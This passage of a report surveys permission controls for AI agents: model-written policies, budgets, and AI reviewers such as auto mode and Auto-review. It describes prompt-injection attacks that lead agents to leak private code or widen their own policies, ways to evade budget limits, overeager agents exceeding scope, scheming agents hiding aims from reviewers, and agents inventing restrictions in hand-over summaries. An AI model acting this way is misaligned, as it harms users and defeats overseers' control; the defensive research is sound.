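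The owner can also write fixed rules that override the model's. If a fixed rule forbids deleting a database, nothing the model writes later can permit it. The model's policy applies wherever the fixed rules don't cover an action, so the model can permit the use of a dangerous tool that the owner forgot to forbid.

### Hand-written and model-written policies

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of agent tasks with planted attacks:

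| Test | Policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Model's first draft only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Model's draft with updates, every widening approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Model's draft with updates, careful human review | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Written by a model | 3.9% |
| ASB | Written by people | 0% |

For AgentDojo, people wrote fixed rules that allowed harmless read-only tools, but they deliberately forbade nothing. The 1.0% was therefore measured with no limit on the permissions the model could add, and every widening it proposed took effect. That is a good result for so little supervision, though the attacks came from a standard benchmark and an attacker with a specific target would try harder.

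The 0% under human review depends on how Shi and colleagues modelled the user, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would refuse to add an attacker's address. The result shows that a careful user could stop these attacks by reviewing the widenings Progent flagged, but a tired user might have approved some of those widenings.

People's rules did better on ASB because the developers knew which tools they had installed, which the model didn't, and allowed only those. Attackers in that benchmark can add malicious tools to the agent's toolkit. In an earlier version of the tests, most of the attacks that got past the model used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person without the list of trusted tools could have told them apart either. A more capable model might not help much, but a fixed rule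 containing the list would.

Overall task completion on AgentDojo was about the same with the first draft as with no policy, but results differed greatly between kinds of work. The same model, writing policies in the same way, gave the Slack agent too little access and the banking agent too much. In the earlier tests, the Slack agent completed 61.9% of its tasks under first drafts and 90.5% once the model could update them, because the model couldn't tell from the requests alone every tool the agent would need. For the banking agent, updates reduced successful attacks from 9.7% to 2.8%, mostly by narrowing drafts that were too broad.

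Updates helped only when one of the stronger models, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the policies. With four weaker models, updates barely improved task completion and let considerably more attacks through. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably write better policies.

An attacker who knows about Progent can also target its policy updates. In the earlier tests, the attack success rate against the banking agent rose from 2.8% to 12.5% when planted text told the model to permit the tools the attack needed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's result may lead an update to relax the policy. The solver detects any relaxation but can't determine whether the task requires it, so its warning doesn't protect an owner who approves every widening.

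In the earlier version, policy updates also took 7.2 seconds of an average task, which lasted 13.25 seconds instead of 4.5.

### Too wide, too narrow, or both

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built Conseca, a system in which a model writes the policy once, at the start. Besides the request, the model sees whatever context the developers trust, such as the names of the user's files and the email addresses of colleagues.

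In one example, Alice asks an agent to read her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The drafted policy lets the agent send email only as Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with a written reason, so someone can check whether the rule matches its purpose.

The draft rule about the subject line is both too narrow and too wide. It would block even an urgent reply headed "Server down", but it would let the agent send any text to any colleague as long as the subject contained the right word.

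Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with fixed rules on 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed rule that forbade only deletion. It completed none with a fixed rule that forbade every change. The agent failed some tasks because Conseca blocked harmless steps, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it.

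Conseca did better than the permissive rule on the one attack tested. An email from an employee asked for every message about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to him. Without a policy, the agent forwarded messages even when the user had asked it only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed rule about forwarding couldn't have distinguished these cases, but a single planted request in a small, hand-built test can't show how reliably a drafted policy does.

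If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email says, Conseca's policy writer can't read the email and has to guess which actions to allow. Developers can let it read more, which would improve its guesses but also give attackers more ways to influence the policy.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured a simpler skill. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program access without sharing their passwords. OAuth divides access into bundles of operations, such as reading email or managing a calendar. (It calls these "scopes", but this report uses the word differently.) Zhu and colleagues gave each model a finished plan and a list of the operations each bundle covered, then asked for the smallest set of bundles that covered the plan.

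GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest sufficient set of permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and two open-weight models found it 20% to 34% of the time. The first three mostly erred by granting too much access. They seldom left out access the plan needed, except on Outlook tasks with several steps. On tasks that involved several services, GPT-5 allowed an average of 1.12 times as many operations as necessary, compared with 2.19 times for Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. The smallest sets allowed about 30 operations on average, so GPT-5 allowed roughly 4 extra operations and Qwen3-30B roughly 36.

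The layout of the permissions affected the results as much as the task did. The models did well on Zoom, where each operation belongs to exactly one bundle. On Google Calendar, some bundles contain others, and error rates could exceed 40% even when the plan had only one step. Names also misled the models. Microsoft's "Mail.Read" is not part of "Mail.ReadWrite", although the names suggest that it is.

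MiniScope avoids these errors by giving the translation to an ordinary optimisation program. The agent writes a plan, the program calculates the smallest set of permission bundles that covers it, and the user approves any new ones. This adds only 1% to 6% to the running time. But if the plan is wrong, the permissions will be too. If planted text has led the agent to plan on forwarding the whole inbox, the program will find the least access needed to do that, and the user will have to notice that the plan is wrong.

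People make similar mistakes when they configure permissions by hand. Zhu and colleagues examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found that six requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations when its tools needed 32. A connector has to serve many tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's ratio of 1.12. But they do suggest that a model's drafts could improve on current practice without being perfect.

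### When there is no single smallest set

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that a task often has no single best set of permissions, although Zhu and colleagues' test assumes that it does. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, more than one set is minimal, meaning that each is sufficient, nothing can be removed from it, and none contains another. The figure for Google's services is only 3.2%. The tasks come from the services' permission tables, not from real use, so the shares in practice could be quite different.

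An agent that needs to find out when a colleague is free might be allowed to read everyone's calendar, or to read and edit only that colleague's. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about privacy or accidental changes. MiniScope treats a set of permissions that covers more operations as more sensitive, so it could rate five ways of reading data as more sensitive than one way of deleting it. Someone who knows the owner's priorities has to set the ranking before "the least privilege for the task" has an exact meaning.

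Even the smallest bundle may be broad, because OAuth authorises kinds of operation. A token that lets an agent send an invitation to one person usually lets it send invitations to anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes authorising the specific operation that the user's task implies, including its details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that deriving such an operation from ordinary language can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. It also recommends that evaluations of these systems count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks stopped. By that standard, Conseca's results should include its two lost tasks as well as the forwarding it blocked.

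### Writing permissions for helpers

An agent that hands work to sub-agents may also have to write their permissions. It is better placed to write theirs than its own because it has just defined the subtask.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes an example with a model trained for the purpose. The main agent had to judge whether a reported change to a land boundary was justified. It assigned satellite images to one sub-agent, survey measurements to another and the legal definition of the boundary to a third. Before training, the model gave its sub-agents much broader access. After training, it limited each one to the tools and files its part required, and the team still completed the task. This is one illustrative case, so it doesn't establish how often the model does this.

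*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose limits come partly from a model's prediction of what access the whole task will need. The model makes this prediction before it receives any text from the repository or the tools. Another program validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the task. When the agent delegates, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get within that ceiling. Because the ceiling is already set when the text arrives, an instruction planted there can't influence it, and neither can the agent's later discovery that the task needs more access.

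### Limits on permissions and on combinations

A ceiling can let an agent write its own policy freely. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a feature of this kind called a permissions boundary. An administrator attaches the boundary to an account, and the account can then do only what both its policy and its boundary allow:

effective permissions = policy ∩ boundary

Suppose the boundary allows an agent to read and write files in one folder, and the agent writes itself a policy that allows it to read those files and delete the backups. It can now read the files, but it can't delete the backups, because the boundary doesn't allow that. It can't write files either, because the boundary only limits permissions and the agent's policy doesn't grant that one. However often the agent rewrites its policy, it stays within the boundary, provided it can't edit or detach the boundary.

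This kind of limit treats each permission separately, but some dangers come from combining permissions. To steal private data through a planted instruction, an attacker needs the agent to read the instruction, access the data and send it somewhere. A coding assistant may have good reasons, on different tasks, to read public issues, open private code and write to a public repository. Removing any one of these permissions would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent some legitimate work.

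Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, lets an agent have any two of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate externally, but not all three in one session. Parkinson and colleagues include this rule in the ceiling of their design. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, combines a ceiling for each job role with a classifier that narrows access to the task and a list of forbidden combinations.

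### Paying for access by the minute

A ceiling on permissions doesn't determine how much access an agent should take below it. Parkinson and colleagues propose charging for access, an approach they call elastic least privilege. They have illustrated it only with a short simulation.

The agent has a small baseline of permissions that cost nothing. It can take more within the envelope that its owner has set, as long as it stays under the ceiling. Each addition is a lease. In the example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and the agent can return it early. The issuer, the program that grants credentials, charges for the leases at this rate:

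cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

The brackets contain one term for each leased permission. The weight w depends on what the permission can change, and is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administrative control.

The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If p is the share of the combination already present, s is 1/(1 − p). Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 for a session with one of the three properties and 3 for a session with two. A third property would make s infinite, so the issuer refuses any permission that would add it. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it.

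The factor h starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 with each request, including refused ones. Each increase halves every 30 minutes. An agent that asks repeatedly, whether because of an error or an attack, soon pays much more.

The agent's permissions draw on a budget that holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover ten minutes of all the permissions the agent would then hold. Otherwise the request goes to the owner. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

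These rules limit how much access the agent can hold over time. Let e be the total weight of its leased permissions at a given moment. Because s and h are never below 1, the agent always pays at least e units a minute, and it can't spend more than it has. Over T minutes, starting with a budget of b:

total of e over the period ≤ b + 5T + any extra the owner grants

An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 300 = 900 in one hour, which is enough to keep 15 repositories readable for the whole hour. If the repositories are private and the agent has already read public issues, s is 3 and the same budget covers at most five. The limit holds even if the agent is hostile and ignores how much of the budget each permission uses.

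The idea of budgeting access is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed measuring the risk of access to secret documents in tokens. Under budget-aware role-based access control, developed in 2012 and 2013, staff obtained permissions by drawing on a budget that expired at the end of each round. Its designers expected staff to use their budgets carefully because those who ran out were more likely to be audited. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an AI agent does not fear audits, so whoever issues the budget has to enforce it.

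### What the build fix costs

The simulated coding assistant begins with permission to read public issues. These are untrusted input, so s is already 1.5. When the user asks it to fix a build in a public repository, the assistant first leases read access to the code. This uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute.

Six minutes later, the agent knows what is wrong and asks for write access. Writing to a public repository is a channel to the outside, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together have a weight of 4, so the price would be 12 units a minute. The earlier request raises it slightly, to about 14. After another six minutes the agent has finished, and it returns both leases. The total is:

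6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

If the agent had leased both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have paid 20 × 12 = 240.

Most of the saving comes from returning the access early. An agent that took both permissions at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units, saving 96. Reading before writing saves the other 51. To benefit from the scheme, an agent therefore has to notice when it has finished with a permission, as well as choose a limited one.

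### What the budget does to an attacker

In the simulated attack, a planted issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. It has read public issues and is now reading private code, so s is 3, and it is charged 3.5 units a minute for the first repository. Repeated requests raise h, and by the eighth repository the agent is charged 49.3 units a minute.

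At that point the budget has about 450 units left. A ninth repository would raise the rate to about 59 units a minute. Ten minutes would use about 590 units, more than the budget has left, so the issuer passes the request to the owner. The owner doesn't respond. Ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses all eight repositories after holding each for between 11 and 18 minutes.

The ceiling protected the code in those eight repositories. The budget didn't, because the agent had plenty of time to read the code. The agent tried twice to open a public pull request, once while it had access to the private repositories and once after it had lost that access, and the issuer refused both times.

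The budget would be even less effective against an agent that gave up its access quickly. Under the same formulas, an agent could lease a private repository, copy it, return the lease after ten seconds and move on to the next. It could copy all 48 private repositories in eight minutes and use only about 160 units of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to exposure and that a disclosure can happen in seconds.

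A minimum charge would help. If every lease used at least ten minutes' worth of budget, the same agent would run out after about nine repositories. JASON's token scheme worked more like this, since it charged for each access. But a minimum charge would also remove much of the reward for returning access early, and early return accounts for most of the saving in the build fix.

Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the ceiling or requiring approval each time to prevent irreversible damage. A budget is better suited to stopping an agent from gradually accumulating access it doesn't need.

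The scheme also makes new attacks possible. An injected agent could stall the user's real task by wasting the budget. It could also compare prices to find out which repositories contain sensitive material, since those cost more. Coarser prices would reveal less, but an honest agent would also learn less from them about which option uses the least authority.

### Do agents respond to prices?

Elastic least privilege influences an agent only if the agent takes its costs into account. Parkinson and colleagues tested part of this when they added labels to ToolPrivBench showing each tool's cost and privilege level. The labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, and DeepSeek-v3.2 used such tools in 71.3% of tasks with the labels, up from 62.9% without them.

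The models reacted to what the labels meant. When the labels gave each tool's typical response time instead, no model became less likely to use powerful tools prematurely, and some became more likely to. On one small model, labeling tools as low, medium or high cost worked better than naming the type of privilege, although that comparison covered only 100 tasks. Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers left most of the effect in place. This helps an owner who can't set every cost accurately, but it also means that a model may follow a wrong cost, including one an attacker has planted in a tool's description.

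In these tests, each tool had a fixed cost listed beside it, but using a tool didn't reduce any budget, and a model could ignore the costs without losing access. It remains untested whether an agent will give up a permission when holding it keeps using up budget, or whether a real budget would make it avoid powerful tools altogether. An agent might also learn to save its budget by leaving work undone. Training that rewards low costs could make this worse unless it also rewards finishing the task.

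### What these limits can't see

A ceiling can forbid a combination of tool properties only after someone has labeled each tool. Suppose a grammar checker sends its text to an outside company, but its label lists no external channel. An agent that has read a planted issue could open private code and pass it to the checker, and the issuer would see only two of the three properties that are forbidden together. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a model could propose labels and an ordinary program could check them against the tool's declared permissions and, where available, its source code. This check would catch the mislabeled grammar checker if its code openly contacts another server. It is harder to verify whether a particular document counts as sensitive.

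The calculated limit also counts the agent's access incorrectly when a tool holds its own credential, because the agent can then act without going through the issuer. The access may be counted as read-only while the tool can change anything. An AWS boundary has the same gap, because it restricts one account and the tool may be using another. The owner has to find these credentials and remove them, or route them through the issuer, before the calculated limit describes what the agent can really do.

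Some attacks need no extra access. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not aim to stop attacks that stay within the least privilege needed for the task, such as a seller tricking an agent into favouring one product over other valid options. Similarly, an agent booking a hotel must have permission to book one. If an attacker plants a review that leads the agent to choose the attacker's hotel, the booking complies with the policy, costs no more than an honest one and stays within the limit set by others.

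## Who should decide when an agent asks for more access?

Designs that use budgets and ceilings settle many requests automatically and pass the rest to the owner. Progent stopped every attack in its tests only when a simulated owner reviewed each request carefully. Real owners may be tired or away from their desks, so the decision could instead go to a separate AI model or stay with the agent.

Most of the evidence concerns requests for single actions, such as running one command. Approving a command slightly widens the agent's access, since the agent couldn't have run it otherwise, but the wider access normally lasts only for that command.

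### People who approve almost everything

Phone users were asked to grant permissions long before AI agents made similar requests. Android used to list an app's permissions when a user installed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. It also cites research that found people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought.

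An Android user saw the permission screen once per app, whereas a coding agent can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, and a careful person would approve most of them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Finding out whether people notice dangerous requests requires a test that includes some.

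In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve clearly dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewing model.

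The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have helped very little.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that were wrongly blocked. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without auto mode's rate of false blocks, which Anthropic measured separately.

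Still, about five in six testers approved an obviously dangerous command even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Fewer prompts might help, but fatigue clearly isn't the only problem.

Weaker evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

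People refuse more often when they review a whole plan. Claude Code can present one before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference is unrelated to safety, since people also reject plans when they prefer another approach. But plans are also often easier to judge than commands because they describe the work in terms people understand.

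A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision.

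Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) didn't always read an agent's request in full before responding. They were more willing to approve an action that matched the task they had given it. Approving on that basis is reasonable, but it gives little protection against an overeager agent, whose extra actions usually look related to the task.

### Giving people better evidence

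Sometimes a permission request leaves out information a person needs to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the filename looks harmless, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file.

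Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
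| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising it around the action's effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 volunteers per interface, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The statement of the effect came from a program that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's own account.

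Half the requests in this test were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests. Reviewing 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each would take nearly an hour and might not turn up a single unsafe one. A person can review requests this carefully only if something else handles most of them.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks. An action can go through three tiers:

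1. **Rules.** Claude Code first applies any rules that forbid an action or always require the user's approval, and Anthropic doesn't let the reviewing model override them. Tools that can't change anything, such as text search, run without review. So do actions the user has specifically allowed, unless the rule is broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. **Project files.** The agent can edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control.
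3. **The reviewing model.** Everything else goes to a second model, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The reviewing model has to determine what an action would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model examines the script. It checks the action against more than 20 rules about what to block, then against a short list of exceptions and what the user asked for.

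The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it approved some overeager actions that the first stage would have stopped.

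The 17% is only about 9 of 52 cases, so the real rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set doesn't include overeager actions that nobody noticed. A model might also find those harder to recognise.

Suppose 20 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. At the measured rates, the model would catch about 17 of them and miss about 3, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. A person who caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions would miss about 17.

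Auto mode therefore lets the agent keep working after a block. It gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so the 17% may not describe the current version. The reviewer now receives some facts that the system looks up itself, such as which unsaved code changes a command could discard. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested auto mode with deliberately difficult cases, and the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

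### How Auto-review works

By default, Codex works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and its actions there need no review. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent can decide in the user's place. OpenAI's documentation for this feature, *Auto-review*, explains that turning it on changes only who reviews the requests, not what the sandbox allows.

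Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need review. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other 3. The user therefore responds 3 times instead of 720.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's staff. Users had already approved all of these requests, and Trębacz and colleagues treated those decisions as correct. If some users approved requests without reading them, a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been right. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent was overeager, such as by sending data somewhere it shouldn't or doing something irreversible. The first version of Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of the overeager cases in its own test, but those came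 from real sessions, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better.

After a refusal, the agent must choose a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. OpenAI ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry still goes through the reviewer. The reviewer can refuse again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of decision.

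### Should the reviewer hear the agent's reasons?

The two companies give their reviewers different evidence:

| What the reviewer sees | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's actions | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Results from tools | No | Yes |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanation from the reviewer so that it can't sway the decision, although a human manager would normally want to know why an employee needed more access. For instance, an agent might write that the user implicitly approved an action earlier. The claim may be sincere, but the reviewer is supposed to decide whether the user approved the action.

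When Anthropic's engineers also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on the overeager cases. The engineers think a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things users had plainly requested.

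This comparison doesn't show how much harm the agent's reasons did by themselves, because the engineers added them at the same time as the tool results. They also don't report how much performance dropped. A cleaner experiment would change only the agent's reasons and keep the request and other evidence the same.

The closest experiment with people was about advice, not access. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, the agent made the best honest case it could for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip.

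On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here. But if an agent explains why it needs write access to a repository, a user with no firm opinion could easily be persuaded, and might then remember the decision as their own.

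AI reviewers seem to respond more to claims of fact than to argument. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that decide on customers' requests, such as refunds and insurance claims. Each request lacked a piece of evidence, so the written criteria required the models to refuse it. Arguments and emotional appeals hardly affected approvals, but an unverified statement that supplied the missing fact increased them for most models. One frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of these requests. The effect may differ for permission requests, which come from agents rather than customers.

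Both results are reasons to replace an agent's claims with checked facts where possible. For example, the system could give the reviewer the status of a failed build, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

These facts, such as who owns a job the agent wants to cancel, could also make up for some of what auto mode's reviewer misses by not seeing tool results. But the system has to get them from a source that strangers can't edit, or they could carry planted instructions too.

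### Related consent is not actual consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer treated consent to something related as consent to the action itself, as with the request to "clean up the PR". The engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

An independent test suggests that much of the problem comes from what users don't specify. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The 128 main tasks were jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions its agent proposed and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code.

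These results are much worse than the developers' own, but the benchmark was deliberately vague about scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved. A reviewer can't apply a rule it hasn't been given, but this one could have treated the missing detail as a reason to ask.

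Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, jobs or services the agent could change, and in which part of the system. They gave the reviewers the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
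| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The first column differs a little from the original results because the reviewers judged the actions afresh.)

Stronger reviewing models didn't bring a similar improvement. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. For Claude Code, a stronger model cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1. But that was only because the model declined to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more legitimate work.

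More evidence helped once the scope was clear. In a version of the test that used the same procedure for nine models, tool results didn't reduce misses under the original requests, but they reduced misses from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated. Stating the scope made ownership relevant, so the reviewer could use the fact that a job belonged to someone else.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user may not know every rule that applies, or may state one incorrectly. Even so, writing down a few standing limits, such as "only my own jobs", could probably improve an owner's reviewer more than paying for a larger model.

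A clear scope doesn't help if the reviewer decides that exceeding it is harmless. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Those are good reasons to worry less about a mistake, but they don't show that the user authorised the action.

### Letting the agent decide

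The agents also did better when Yang and colleagues stated the scope. Across 384 new runs of the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. This result supports letting an agent apply a clear limit to its own work, at least when nobody is trying to mislead it.

An agent usually asks for more access because the stated scope doesn't cover what it thinks the task requires, so the scope can't settle whether to grant the request. The agent has also been working towards finishing the task and may already have chosen the action it is asking about. A separate reviewer doesn't have a plan to defend, even if it uses the same model. In Yang and colleagues' test, for instance, Qwen Code used Qwen 3.7 Max as both the agent and the reviewer.

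An agent can also lose track of what its principal approved. On a long task, an agent may write a summary for whichever agent continues the work. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that these summaries sometimes contain restrictions nobody set, often because the agent had earlier reasoned that an ordinary action needed approval. Replacing the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with a specific one reduced the share of summaries containing such restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8% in one set of tests and from 1.8% to 0.3% in another.

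The record of approvals should come from the system that received them, even if the agent writes the rest of the summary, because an invented approval would be more dangerous than an invented restriction.

The agent still has to notice when it should ask. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, though asking may not have been the cause. Auto mode and Auto-review also leave most decisions to the agent. In OpenAI's illustration, about 93% of the agent's actions never reach a reviewer because they stay inside the sandbox. The agent can act freely there because someone else has decided what the sandbox contains.

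### An agent that hides its intentions

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't a defence against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need approval.

Withholding the agent's reasons from the reviewer prevents a dishonest explanation from influencing the decision. The reviewer can still block a plainly harmful action, but it may have no way to tell when a harmless-looking action is part of a harmful plan. Anthropic therefore treats monitoring of the model's reasoning as a separate safeguard that complements the review of its actions. This monitoring might catch a plan that the agent writes down, but not one it conceals.

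The reviewer may also share the agent's flaws. An owner worried about scheming therefore can't rely on the reviewer alone, even if it scores well on catching overeager actions, and needs a fixed limit on anything that would be catastrophic.

### What should still go to a person

A reviewing model can pass a doubtful request to the user instead of refusing it, but that helps only if the user decides well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task.

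In one group, a model approved 8 actions itself and sent the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far. The participants approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% in a group that reviewed every action, so having the model pick out the doubtful ones didn't make people stricter.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Most of them had postponed the decision, and they were no stricter when they had to make it.

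These approvals weren't necessarily mistakes, because a user is entitled to extend a task. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, which many travellers would welcome. Far fewer approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Yan counts both as overreach because neither was part of the original task, but a user who understands an action and wants it has authorised it. The simulation couldn't show how many participants wanted what they approved, because none of them was actually travelling.

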